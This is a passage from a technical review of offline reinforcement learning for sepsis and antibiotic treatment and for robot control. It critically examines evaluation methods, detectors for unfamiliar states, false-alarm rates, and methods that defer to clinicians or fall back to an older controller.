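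On records from 128 other intensive care units, the median estimated value was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors. Gottesman and colleagues give a rough formula that relates such values to the death rate $m$ when a stay lasts $T$ blocks:

$$V\approx\gamma^{T}\big(100(1-m)-100m\big)$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and $T=14$, the doctors' value corresponds to a death rate of about 17 per cent, close to the 16.4 per cent in the records, and the AI Clinician's value corresponds to about 1.4 per cent. The conversion ignores differences in length of stay, but cutting deaths by more than nine tenths through better doses of two existing treatments would be extraordinary. The estimate of the AI Clinician's value is probably far too optimistic.

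The 2018 paper also reports that death rates were lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones, and rose as doses went further above or below them. Gottesman and colleagues found similar U-shaped curves whether the recommendations came from their learned policy, were random, or were always to give no treatment. The sickest patients die most often and receive the largest doses, so their doses are far from almost any recommendation. Another weakness, which Komorowski and colleagues mention, is that their original graph averages the differences over a patient's stay. A patient who received a litre more fluid than recommended and later a litre less therefore counts as a perfect match.

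### Shorter time steps

Jeter and colleagues also objected to the four-hour blocks. Within one block, a patient's blood pressure can collapse, a doctor can start vasopressors in response, and the pressure can recover. The summary of that block may then pair a normal average pressure with a vasopressor dose, and the policy could learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal pressure. Komorowski and colleagues concede that four hours is "quite coarse" and describe it as a compromise between data availability and following rapid changes.

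Shorter blocks show these changes more clearly but make importance sampling harder. An 80-hour record has 20 four-hour blocks or 80 one-hour blocks. If doctors agreed with the policy 80 per cent of the time in each block, their treatment would match it throughout for about 1.2 per cent of patients with four-hour blocks, and about two in 100 million with one-hour blocks. Real agreement is less random from hour to hour, so the drop would be smaller, but shorter blocks would still leave fewer matching patients.

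Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compared time blocks of one, two, four and eight hours on the same patients. They trained policies with BCQ, which ruled out a treatment if the estimated probability of doctors giving it was below a threshold. They also paired each patient's state with the treatment given in the next block, so that a blood pressure reading couldn't already reflect the treatment it was supposed to prompt.

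To compare the policies fairly, Sun and Tang also tested each one on records divided into blocks of other lengths. When they used one-hour data to test a policy trained on four-hour blocks, for example, they repeated its recommendation for four hours. They capped the importance weights and reported the effective sample size.

The best block length depended on how Sun and Tang modelled the doctors' behaviour. One-hour and two-hour blocks gave the best and most stable estimated results overall with a fixed model that looked up the most similar recorded states, but the pattern was different with a neural network trained alongside the policy. This is a reason to reconsider the four-hour convention, but Sun and Tang also relied on importance sampling, so their results don't show that shorter blocks would save lives. Shorter blocks also don't give the policy a way to detect unusual patients, because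 the look-up model always finds some nearest recorded states, even when none is close.

### A guardian that works during training

Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) address rare patients more directly in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*. They object that CQL discourages unrecorded treatments but doesn't account for where a series of recorded treatments may lead. Their method, OGSRL, trains a classifier called an out-of-distribution guardian. The classifier outputs 1 for a combination of patient state and treatment outside the region the data cover, and 0 otherwise.

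OGSRL also learns a model of how patients respond to treatment and searches for a policy that solves

$$\max_\pi V_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_{\hat g}(\pi)\le\bar c_{\hat g},\qquad V_{c_j}(\pi)\le\bar c_j\ \text{ for every }j$$

$V_r$ is the expected total reward in the learned model, and $V_{\hat g}$ is the expected discounted number of steps that the guardian marks as outside the data. The remaining constraints are ordinary cost limits based on medical knowledge, such as a limit on the risk of low blood pressure. The guardian's constraint closely resembles the one that Li, Misra and colleagues found to be implicit in pessimistic training, but Yan and colleagues impose it explicitly.

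The theoretical version of the guardian defines the region as the smallest set that leaves out at most a fraction $\alpha_c$ of the recorded combinations. If $\alpha_c$ is 5 per cent and there are 100,000 recorded blocks, the region can leave out up to 5,000 of them, and these will tend to be the unusual ones. Some patients in the log can therefore count as outside the data. If every treatment for such a patient counts as outside, the constraint can't help to choose among the treatments, as with MOReL's HALT state.

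Yan and colleagues prove that a policy which meets the constraint stays inside the data for a fixed number of steps with high probability, given enough samples. The printed condition is

$$N>\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2(\alpha_c-\alpha)}}$$

where $\delta$ is the allowed probability that the guardian's region extends beyond the true support, and $\alpha$ is a probability level below $\alpha_c$. With $\delta=0.05$ and a gap of 0.01 between $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha$, 13 samples would be enough. This seems far too few to outline the range of recorded patients and treatments. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard basis for bounds of this kind, has the square on the gap instead and would require about 15,000, so the formula may contain a slip. The experiments also use simpler measures of distance or density in place of the classifier in the theorem.

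The guardian affects only training. Yan and colleagues contrast it with methods that check actions just before they are taken, and say that theirs "operates entirely offline". Training with it can make a policy avoid treatments that lead patients into conditions with few records, but it doesn't stop the finished policy from recommending a dose for a patient who arrives in such a condition.

Yan and colleagues report that their policy reduces estimated mortality by 78 per cent compared with the doctors' decisions in the Boston sepsis records. If the baseline were the 18.9 per cent 90-day mortality among the AI Clinician's Boston patients, mortality would fall to about 4 per cent. The reduction is a prediction, because no patient received the policy's treatment. Like the AI Clinician's estimate, it is large enough to raise doubts about the evaluation.

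### Penalties based on distance

Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, adds a penalty for rarity to IQL, which already avoids estimating the values of unrecorded actions. The method, Geo-IQL, represents each recorded state and action as a point and measures its average distance to the ten nearest recorded points. The 30 per cent of points in the densest regions receive no penalty. For the others, the reward becomes

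$$r-\lambda(U)\,U,\qquad\lambda(U)=\lambda_0\Big(2-\frac{1.5}{1+U}\Big)$$

where $U$ measures how far a point's average distance exceeds the threshold, on a standardised scale. If $U$ is 1, the penalty is $1.25\lambda_0$, and if $U$ is 3, it is about $4.9\lambda_0$. Isolated points thus lose much more than their distance alone would suggest.

Wanjari computes all the penalties before training, and only for recorded points. Treatments that no doctor gave and patients unlike any in the log therefore receive no penalty, so the claim that the penalty "forces the agent to return" to the data goes too far. The penalty does make the method rely less on isolated records, which should help with a rare dose for an ordinary patient. For a rare patient, though, every recorded dose may be about equally isolated, so the penalties may hardly change which dose looks best.

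The sepsis results compare the two methods' choices with the doctors'. Deviation is the difference between the recommended dose and the dose the doctor gave.

| Measure | IQL | Geo-IQL |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with doctors, whole stay | 68.7% | 64.2% |
| Agreement with doctors, last few steps | 75.0% | 86.4% |
| Vasopressor deviation | 0.496 | 0.572 |
| Fluid deviation | 0.020 | 0.046 |
| Advantage over doctors by the method's own Q-values | −0.017 | 0.014 |
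| Entropy (lower means more confident) | 0.826 | 0.692 |

None of these results measures survival, although Wanjari interprets them as safe improvement on the doctors' decisions. The advantage over doctors is calculated from the same Q-values that trained the policy, so it would look positive even if those values were wrong. Both dose deviations increased, although Wanjari lists them as safety measures. Agreement with doctors in the last steps improved considerably, but some of those steps came just before a patient died, when the doctor's choice may not have been the best.

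The entropy figure also weakens a claim of caution. Wanjari counts lower entropy as an improvement because it shows a more confident policy, but a cautious system should become less confident when a patient's closest matches are few and distant.

### Records from other hospitals and evidence of harm

A policy trained in one hospital may classify patients in another as familiar even when their illnesses, or only their records, differ. The AI Clinician was tested on data from 128 outside units, a wider test than most studies attempt, but its developers had first excluded 331 other units because of poor or missing data. They also had to use deaths in hospital instead of deaths within 90 days. In the outside database, they found more than 10,000 different free-text labels for prescriptions of one vasopressor, norepinephrine. A mistake in translating such labels could give the policy wrong information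 about a patient without making the record look unusual.

Jeter and colleagues point out that the relation between doses and deaths differed between the databases. In the Boston data, patients who received about 1.2 litres less fluid than recommended had nearly twice the death rate, while in the outside data the same shortfall made no apparent difference. Komorowski and colleagues reply that the Boston curve was noisier because its test set was much smaller, with 3,417 patients against about 80,000. Both sides recognise that graphs of this kind have serious limits. The mismatch between the databases is a reason to doubt that the policy transfers well, but it doesn't show that the advice was worse in the other hospitals.

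None of these record-based studies shows that a policy harmed or helped a patient, because no policy treated one. The evidence of bad advice is strongest for the policies that Gottesman and colleagues and Jeter and colleagues trained themselves. Komorowski and colleagues say that the AI Clinician, too, "could have learnt some incorrect decisions" and that it is "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. Three of its developers, Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, also co-wrote Gottesman and colleagues' 2018 critique and *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019), which Gottesman led.

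The 2018 critique recommends that researchers limit policies to treatments doctors have given and keep them close to doctors' usual practice. It compares the realistic aim to helping clinicians "mimic the best doctors at their best moments". Following this advice makes a policy easier to evaluate and rules out the most reckless suggestions. It gives less protection to a kind of patient that no doctor in the records treated, because there is no usual practice to stay close to.

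Doctors who see a recommendation before acting on it might catch a bad one. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an experiment that used 24 patient scenarios and the AI Clinician's suggested doses. Experts chose half of the scenarios, including some in which only the fluid dose or only the vasopressor dose resembled what the original doctors had given. A design like this can show whether unusual advice changes what doctors prescribe. It could also test whether they respond differently when the screen shows that a dose is based on five earlier patients rather than five thousand.

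## Whether unfamiliar states can be detected at run time

To detect unfamiliar states, a deployed policy needs a score for how unfamiliar each state is and a threshold that triggers an alarm. For example, software can show a doctor that a dose is based on only five earlier patients if it counts those patients. Conservative training doesn't provide such a check. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) notes that conservative offline methods keep the policy within the support of its data but "are not designed to detect OOD shifts".

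Scores that might help detect an unfamiliar state include the policy's certainty, its Q-values, disagreement between networks, distance from recorded states, and errors in predicting the next state. All of them can look normal even when the state is unfamiliar.

### Certainty and Q-values

The cheapest score comes from the policy's action probabilities. Their entropy is

$$H(\pi(s))=-\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

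which is zero when the policy is certain of one action and highest when all actions are equally likely. The hope is that training makes the policy certain in familiar states and leaves it uncertain elsewhere.

In *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) trained each policy online on four levels of CoinRun, a platform game with program-generated levels, and tested whether its entropy was higher on new levels. They measured this with the AUC, the probability that the policy's entropy is higher in a random unfamiliar state than in a random familiar one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

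When entropy was used to detect unfamiliar states, eight fully trained policies had AUCs between 0.52 and 0.76. Snapshots of the same policies taken after their first training update had higher AUCs, between 0.71 and 0.78. After one update, a policy has barely begun to learn which actions to take, so that learning can't explain low entropy. The entropy probably reflected some other difference between the images. Sedlmeier and colleagues' claim that entropy "reliably detects" new states doesn't fit the results for fully trained policies.

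A policy's entropy can also be lower outside its training data than inside, as in the earlier example with one state variable. It may be high in a familiar state simply because several actions work equally well there. TD3+BC's policy outputs a single action, so it has no action probabilities to check.

The gap between the best and second-best Q-values has similar problems. It measures how much the choice of action seems to matter. If two ways round a table are equally good, the gap is zero even in a room that the training data covers thoroughly. Extrapolation can also produce a large gap in a room the robot has never entered.

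A low Q-value can mean that a state is dangerous or that it is unfamiliar. Suppose the walking robot's best action usually has a Q-value of about 50, but in some posture it is 3. If the log contains hundreds of falls from that posture, 3 is an accurate forecast. The log is then good evidence about which torque gives the best chance of staying upright, and the policy should choose that torque. But if the posture is new and the value is low because of a penalty, the ranking of torques may be worthless.

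Conservative training adds to this ambiguity because it subtracts a penalty from the expected return and stores only the result. An expected return of 3 with no penalty gives the same Q-value as an expected return of 43 with a penalty of 40. A high Q-value doesn't show that a state is familiar either, since CQL applies its penalty only at recorded states.

### Networks that drift towards a constant

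Whether such scores give any warning depends on how neural networks extrapolate. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that the outputs of very wide networks with ReLU units, a common type, approach straight lines along any direction from the origin. Such a Q-function could keep rising or falling as the robot moved further from its data.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a different pattern for inputs with many dimensions, such as images and text. As inputs became less like the training data, the networks' outputs often drifted towards a constant. This constant was usually close to the best single guess for someone who can't see the input:

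$$f^*=\arg\min_f\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\mathcal L(f,y_i)$$

Here $y_i$ are the correct answers in the training data and $\mathcal L$ is the training loss. With squared error, the best guess is the average of the $y_i$. The trend held fairly consistently across eight datasets and three loss functions.

Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to how signals pass through a network. Each layer multiplies its input by learned weights and adds a constant. The weights respond strongly to patterns in the training data. An unfamiliar input matches those patterns less well, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer. The constants then largely determine the output, which ends up close to the best single guess. The researchers measured this shrinkage in trained networks and proved related results for simplified ones.

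With a suitable training loss, the drift can make a system cautious. In one experiment, an agent earned 1 point for labelling an image correctly, lost 4 for a wrong label, and got 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common labels, the average reward for any fixed label is

$$0.1\times1+0.9\times(-4)=-3.5$$

If a network predicts the reward of each action, its predictions should therefore drift towards −3.5 for every label and 0 for abstaining, so the agent abstains. On four datasets, agents trained this way abstained more often as the images became less familiar. A standard classifier almost never abstained, because it was trained to predict the correct label and abstaining was never the correct label. The two approaches earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the advantage of reward prediction grew as the images became less familiar.

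This is encouraging for offline reinforcement learning, because Q-values also predict reward. But a Q-function that drifted to a constant would favour the action with the best average value in the log. If the log contains only walking, that action is probably an ordinary walking torque. The policy would act cautiously only if the log included a cautious action with a high enough average value. TD3+BC's policy might drift towards the average recorded torque, which may not suit any posture. The finding also may not carry over to robots, because Kang and colleagues leave Q-learning and imitation to future work, and a robot's state often has only a few dozen numbers, far fewer than an image.

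Outputs did not always move toward the constant on unfamiliar inputs. When images of digits were altered to fool a classifier, its outputs moved further away. A network that estimated age from faces moved toward the constant on blurry images, but it predicted higher ages as impulse noise, which adds isolated wrong pixels, increased. Perhaps it treated the uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can thus produce an extreme prediction if it contains a strong version of a familiar cue.

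### Disagreement between networks

Several networks trained on the same data may produce different outputs where the data is sparse. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) builds a detector on the assumption that training reduces uncertainty about Q-values at recorded states and actions and leaves it higher elsewhere. Many offline methods already train several Q-functions and use their disagreement as a penalty, as *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. The same networks could keep running after deployment.

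*Robust Bandwidth Estimation for Real-Time Communication with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses disagreement between Q-functions to decide when to override an offline policy that controls the bitrate of a live connection. When the disagreement exceeds a threshold, a conventional algorithm takes over. Strong disagreement can mean that the state is unfamiliar or that the policy never learned a stable action there. Both are reasons to distrust the policy, so this ambiguity matters less than the ambiguity of a low Q-value.

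Agreement among the networks is harder to interpret because they may share a mistake, as with the ignored pump setting in the cooling plant. The drift that Kang and colleagues found could make this worse. If all the networks' outputs approach the same constant, their disagreement will shrink in the least familiar states, where it should be largest.

### Distance and prediction error

Distance from the recorded states is a more direct measure of unfamiliarity. The Mahalanobis distance compares a state with the average recorded state $\mu$ and uses the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ to allow for how much the readings normally vary together:

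$$d(s)^2=(s-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)$$

Suppose the robot's log contains leans near −10 and 10 degrees but nothing in between. The average lean is 0, so a score based on distance from the average rates an upright posture as the most familiar, even though the log doesn't contain one. A density estimate avoids this error by checking for recorded states nearby, but when states have many dimensions, even familiar ones have few close neighbours. Generative models may do better. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) trains one diffusion model on recorded states and another on recorded actions, but uses them to detect unrecorded actions during training.

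Distance also can't show whether the world still works as it did during recording. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) examines a related problem in recommendation, online shopping and clinical triage. If a system acts only when its confidence is above a threshold, raising the threshold should make the remaining decisions more accurate. This mostly worked when the problem was missing data, but when film preferences changed over time, confidence based on the number of earlier observations broke the pattern as often as random abstention did. Using disagreement between models and the recency of the data helped, but didn't fully solve the problem. The walking robot has the same difficulty on a polished floor, because a posture with ten thousand records still looks completely familiar.

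A detector can reveal such a change by measuring prediction error, the difference between what a dynamics model predicts and what happens. On the polished floor, the foot slides further than predicted, so the error rises. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) proposed a detector of this kind that uses a recurrent network to take earlier steps into account.

But a large prediction error can also come from an ordinary transition that is hard to predict, as Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) point out in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*. For the robot, a foot hitting the ground may be one such transition. They also note that an agent can be in an unfamiliar region where every transition is easy to predict. A robot lying motionless on its back has a very predictable next state, even if the log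 contains no such posture. Prediction error is also available only after an action has taken effect, so it can't warn against the first bad action.

### Detection rates in OOD-RL-Bench

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight detectors on nine faults in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft with eight state variables and four engine commands. Each run lasted up to 500 steps, and the fault began a third of the way through. The table shows the detector with the highest AUC for each fault. "False alarms" is the share of fault-free steps that the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95 per cent of the faulty steps. The delay uses a separate threshold, set in advance on fault-free data, and a delay of 334 steps means that the detector never raised an alarm.

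| Fault | Best detector | AUC | False alarms | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Sensor dropout | Window statistics | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
| Broken correlations | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0% | 0 |
| Shifted readings | Density | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0 |
| Delayed readings | Prediction error | 0.697 | 84.6% | 323 |
| Stuck actuator | Density | 0.919 | 50.9% | 45 |
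| Larger movements | Prediction error | 0.927 | 17.0% | 297 |
| Gradually larger movements | Prediction error | 0.869 | 48.7% | 326 |
| Larger movements after one command | Prediction error | 0.636 | 87.6% | 334 |

Window statistics summarise recent readings, such as by their average and spread. Sensor dropout randomly sets readings to zero. Correlations are broken by shuffling some readings in time so that they no longer fit the others. A stuck actuator keeps repeating an earlier engine command.

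The nearly perfect results are all for corrupted readings. Mittag and colleagues made the first five faults by altering recordings of normal flights, so the spacecraft had stayed on its usual course. Only the last four faults changed the flight and could carry the spacecraft into unfamiliar states, and the best AUCs for these faults ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Small changes were especially hard to detect. Prediction error had an AUC of only 0.61 when movements were 15 per cent larger than normal.

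Across all nine faults, prediction error had the highest average AUC, at 0.87, compared with 0.72 for ensemble disagreement and 0.65 for Mahalanobis distance. It was also the slowest to raise an alarm, because its threshold was the highest error seen in fault-free validation data. Window statistics detected larger movements after 27 steps, with an AUC of 0.90. When readings were delayed, they raised an alarm after 73 steps on average, but their AUC was only 0.53, so many of those alarms were probably false ones that happened to come after the fault began.

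Some detectors' scores rise during a run even when nothing is wrong, so comparing late faulty steps with early normal ones can make a detector look better than it is. The benchmark corrects for this by comparing faulty and fault-free runs at the same step, which lowered one detector's average AUC from 0.90 to 0.54.

Mittag and colleagues later tested fifteen detectors in six environments. Their new method, ACTI, had an average AUC of 0.958, against 0.917 for the prediction-error method. The comparison covered only four faults, three of them corrupted recordings, and left out delayed readings and changed movements. ACTI compares a model that predicts forwards with one that predicts backwards. A version with only the forward model did about as well, and they recommend using that simpler version. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) also reports good results from a simple detector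 that uses only an episode's average and its similarity to a summary of the training data.

### Detectors for policies trained offline

The LunarLander policy learned online, and the follow-up study also used the standard online methods DQN and TD3. Neither study shows how well detectors work with conservatively trained offline policies.

Mittag and colleagues fitted their LunarLander detectors to 30 fault-free runs of the policy they were monitoring. Before deployment, an offline policy has no such runs, only the log from the behaviour policy. A policy that improves on the behaviour policy visits different states, so a detector fitted to the log may flag the improvement as a fault. To fit the detector to the new policy's own runs, someone first has to let that policy control the machine.

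*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the offline case, because its robot policies learned by copying recorded demonstrations. One of its scores is the error of a network trained on successful demonstrations to reproduce the outputs of a fixed network with random weights. This error tends to rise on unfamiliar inputs, because the network was not trained on them. The researchers then ran the policies and used the scores from successful runs to set a threshold that varies during the task.

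They report that their best detector was faster and more accurate than earlier ones. Conformal prediction, the method for setting the threshold, gives a statistical guarantee on the false alarm rate if later normal runs resemble the calibration runs. It doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch a given share of failures.

Xu and colleagues aimed to detect failures rather than unfamiliar states. In one test, a robot had to fold a towel that started crumpled next to a blue spatula, and neither condition appeared in its training data. The robot usually failed but sometimes succeeded. An alarm for every unfamiliar state would have interrupted the successful runs too. It would also miss failures in familiar conditions, such as when a robot drops an object.

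### Why most alarms may be false

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if unfamiliar states are rare. Suppose 1 per cent of the states that the walking robot meets are unfamiliar. The detector catches 95 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of familiar states. Out of 10,000 states, it correctly flags 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones. The share of alarms that are correct is

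$$\frac{0.95\times0.01}{0.95\times0.01+0.05\times0.99}\approx0.16$$

About one alarm in six is correct. If only 0.1 per cent of states are unfamiliar, that share falls to 2 per cent.

OOD-RL-Bench avoids this problem because it compares equal numbers of faulty and fault-free steps. With that balance, 95 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be correct. For larger movements, the benchmark reports 17 per cent false alarms, but if only 1 per cent of steps were faulty, about 5 per cent of the alarms would be correct.

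With a stricter threshold, more of the alarms would be correct, but the detector would miss more unfamiliar states. If the threshold reduced the false alarm rate to 0.5 per cent and the detection rate to 80 per cent, 62 per cent of alarms would be correct. Which threshold is better depends on how harmful a false alarm is, and therefore on what the robot does after an alarm.

### Repeated errors and late alarms

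If errors at successive steps were independent, requiring three alarms in a row would reduce the false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to 0.0125 per cent and still catch 86 per cent of unfamiliar three-step stretches. If 1 per cent of all three-step stretches were unfamiliar, about 99 per cent of the alarms would then be correct.

But errors at successive steps are correlated, because a robot's posture changes little between readings. A detector that wrongly flags one posture will probably flag the next few too. In the extreme case where all three results are always the same, waiting for three results makes no difference, and only 16 per cent of alarms are correct. Missed detections also cluster. A 5 per cent miss rate could mean that the detector misses a few steps of every departure from the data, or that it misses one departure in twenty completely.

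Combining scores from several steps can still improve detection. In the tests of ACTI, averaging the score over 20 steps raised the AUC by 0.04 at a middle level of severity, more than either adding the action or adjusting for the time within a run did. But averaging slows the response to a sudden change.

A robot may not have that time. If it makes 50 decisions a second, the 45-step delay for the stuck actuator is 0.9 seconds, and by then it may be too late to keep a stumbling robot from falling. The density detector reacts to the unusual positions that the fault causes, so it can raise an alarm only after some of the damage has happened. Slower machines can have the same problem. In a cooling plant that makes one decision every five minutes, 45 steps would take almost four hours, so a detector there would need to check the sensors more often than the policy acts.

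## Adding an option to defer or fall back

Flagging an unfamiliar state is useful only if the system can then do something better than follow the learned policy. Designers can make deferral one of the policy's actions, train a separate rule that decides who acts, return to the old controller in states with few records, or give a clinician several acceptable treatments to choose from. Each approach needs a way to judge when the alternative is better, and in most published versions that judgement is itself learned from data.

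### A defer action for antibiotic prescriptions

Doctors who treat a urinary tract infection usually choose an antibiotic days before the laboratory can report which drugs the bacteria resist. Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes*, trained policies to make this choice from the records of 13,682 women in Boston. The policies could prescribe two first-line drugs or two second-line drugs. Second-line drugs work more often, but overusing them spreads resistance. The reward for drug $a$ was

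$$r(a)=\omega\,Y(a)+(1-\omega)\,(1-C(a))$$

where $Y(a)$ is 1 if the drug works and $C(a)$ is 1 if it is a second-line drug. With $\omega=0.92$, an effective first-line drug earns 1 and an effective second-line drug earns 0.92.

Boominathan and colleagues then added deferral as a fifth action, with the reward

$$r(\text{defer})=r(a_{\text{doctor}})+\lambda$$

Suppose the policy gets a bonus $\lambda$ of 0.1 for deferring to the doctor. If the doctor's choice earns 0.7 and the policy's own choice earns 0.9, deferring is worth 0.8, so the policy acts. If the policy's choice earns only 0.75, the policy defers, even though the doctor's choice is slightly worse.

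The researchers trained the policy on patients from 2007 to 2013 and tested it on patients from 2014 to 2016, scoring each choice against laboratory results. When the policy deferred on 45 per cent of patients, it prescribed ineffective drugs to the rest 2.0 percentage points less often than doctors did, and second-line drugs 20 points less often. When it deferred on 85 per cent, the differences grew to 3.1 and 29 points, evidently because it had learned to keep the cases that doctors handled worst.

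The total benefit still shrank. A 2.0-point improvement for 55 per cent of patients averages 1.1 points across all patients, while a 3.1-point improvement for 15 per cent averages less than 0.5.

This is a sensible way to share work, but it doesn't make the policy cautious about unfamiliar patients. Boominathan and colleagues describe it as leaving simple cases to physicians. When a patient is unlike any in the records, the policy defers only if it happens to predict that doctors will do well with her. Second-line drugs also fell from about 43 per cent of prescriptions in the training years to 34 per cent in the test years, so the policy had learned the value of deferring to doctors whose prescribing differed from that in the test years.

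Antibiotics are also an unusually easy case because the laboratory tests all four drugs on each sample, so the rewards for deferring and for every alternative are known for each training patient. A sepsis record shows only what happened after the treatment the doctor gave, and the value of one dose depends on later doses.

### Deferring now or one step later

Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, extend deferral to series of decisions. Their method, sequential learning to defer (SLTD), takes a fixed policy trained elsewhere and a log of experts' decisions at the place where the policy will run. At each step it compares deferring now with letting the policy act now and reconsidering at the next step. It defers if

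$$P\big(V_{\text{policy now}}(s)<V_{\text{expert now}}(s)-c\big)>\tau$$

Here $c$ is a penalty for using the expert's time, and $\tau$ is a threshold the designers choose. Both values are calculated assuming that the same deferral rule will determine whether the policy or the expert acts at each later step.

SLTD fits a separate model of the dynamics for each time step, since a patient or a virus may change during treatment. It uses Bayesian inference to get a distribution over the models that could have produced the log. To estimate the probability that deferring now is better, it draws models from this distribution, works backwards from the last step in each, and calculates the fraction in which deferring now is better. If deferring is better in 14 of 20 models, the probability is 0.7.

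Joshi and colleagues use a small test with eight states to show why the comparison must account for future rewards. State 6 gives a reward of -5 and every other state gives 1. The fixed policy makes its mistakes in states 2, 3 and 4, where the reward is still normal but a wrong action makes state 6 more likely. SLTD deferred in those states. When deferring carried no penalty, a version that considered only the immediate reward deferred only in state 6, which was too late to avoid reaching it.

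The other tests used a diabetes simulator and the records of 32,960 people with HIV. In the simulator, one patient's characteristics gradually changed into another's over 24 hours. In the table, higher values are better, and the last column shows SLTD with only one sampled model.

| Test | Policy alone | Expert alone | SLTD | Steps deferred | SLTD, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight states | −1.8 | 5.5 | 8.0 | 51% | 8.0 |
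| Diabetes simulator | 13.2 | 34.2 | 36.9 | 40% | 36.7 |
| HIV, first case | 5.8 | 14.1 | 14.8 | 34% | 9.3 |
| HIV, second case | 3.3 | 5.6 | 8.8 | 46% | 6.5 |

Sharing control between the policy and the expert did better than using either alone, although in the first HIV case the margin over the expert barely exceeded its statistical uncertainty. Sampling many models made little difference in the simulated tests but a large difference on the HIV records, which is good evidence that a deferral rule should allow for errors in its own model. The HIV values are estimates, because no patient received treatment under shared control.

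These tests involve real changes in conditions, but SLTD's deferral rule had a log from the changed environment, and the "clinician" in the diabetes test was another program that had learned under the changed dynamics. So the new conditions were unfamiliar only to the fixed policy. Joshi and colleagues also assume that the expert follows the known expert policy exactly whenever SLTD defers.

In a state that is also missing from that log, SLTD would have only its prior assumptions. If those treat all actions alike, deferring should look better in about half of the sampled models, or fewer once the charge $c$ is subtracted. SLTD would then let the policy act if $\tau$ were 0.6, but defer if $\tau$ were 0.4 and the charge were small. A lack of data moves the probability that deferring is better towards one half, so whether SLTD is cautious in an unfamiliar state depends largely on whether its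 designers set $\tau$ above or below one half.

Joshi and colleagues also measured how much of the uncertainty about the outcome came from uncertainty about the model and how much from chance. In one sample run from the eight-state test and one from the diabetes simulator, uncertainty about the model accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variance at the first deferral, so a lack of data is very unlikely to have prompted those two deferrals.

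### Handovers in a simulated car

A log of experts working alone doesn't record what happens when a machine hands them control halfway through a task. *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage* (Straitouri, Singla and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with two-stage training. The first stage uses recordings of a human driving alone. In the second, the human and the machine drive together, and the method learns the machine's policy and a triage rule that determines who acts at each step.

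The test is a three-lane road made of cells, with penalties of 2 for driving onto grass, 4 for hitting a stone and 10 for coming dangerously close to a car. The simulated human has a blind spot. When the human overlooked cars and the machine overlooked grass, the combined system had lower penalties than either alone.

In another scenario, the machine overlooked stones, and the human overlooked cars for one step after taking over. Straitouri and colleagues compared their method with one that learned when to switch but kept the machine's policy fixed. In an example run, the fixed-policy version gave the human control to avoid a stone, which carried a penalty of 4, and the human then drove into a car's cell, which carried a penalty of 10. The full method had learned to leave the machine in control at that point.

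This shows how a handover can cause harm that can't be foreseen from an offline log. Straitouri and colleagues programmed the lapse into their simulated human, so the result doesn't show how often real drivers make such mistakes. Their remedy also required 200,000 episodes of online practice in this scenario.

### Returning to the old controller where records are few

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, use a simple count to decide when to trust the learned policy. Their method, SPIBB, needs both the log and the behaviour policy that produced it, which they call the baseline. If the log contains an action in some state fewer than $N_\wedge$ times, the new policy must choose that action exactly as often as the baseline does:

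$$\pi(a\mid s)=\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\quad\text{if}\quad N(s,a)<N_\wedge$$

The rest of the probability goes to the well-recorded action with the highest estimated value.

A posture in the walking robot's log might have 100 rows, in which the old controller chose a moderate torque 60 times, a weak torque 30 times and a strong torque 10 times, matching its usual proportions. If $N_\wedge$ is 20, SPIBB keeps the strong torque's probability at 10 per cent and gives the other 90 per cent to whichever of the other two torques has the higher value. If the posture had only 15 rows, or none, no torque would reach the threshold and SPIBB would copy the old controller completely.

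SPIBB therefore specifies what to do in an unfamiliar state, which CQL and TD3+BC don't. It can do this because the old controller is still available to supply an action there. When doctors made the recorded decisions, there is no such program to copy, so a doctor would have to decide in the states that the count rule flags.

A looser version lets the policy choose a rare action less often than the baseline does, but never more often. It loses the safety guarantee, but Laroche and colleagues found that it was safer than the stricter version in their tests. The two versions behave identically in a state where every action is rare, because if no action's probability can exceed the baseline's, the probabilities add up to 1 only when they all equal the baseline's.

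The guarantee for the strict version is that, with high probability, its return in the real environment is at most $\zeta$ below the baseline's. The count behind a guarantee of this kind is

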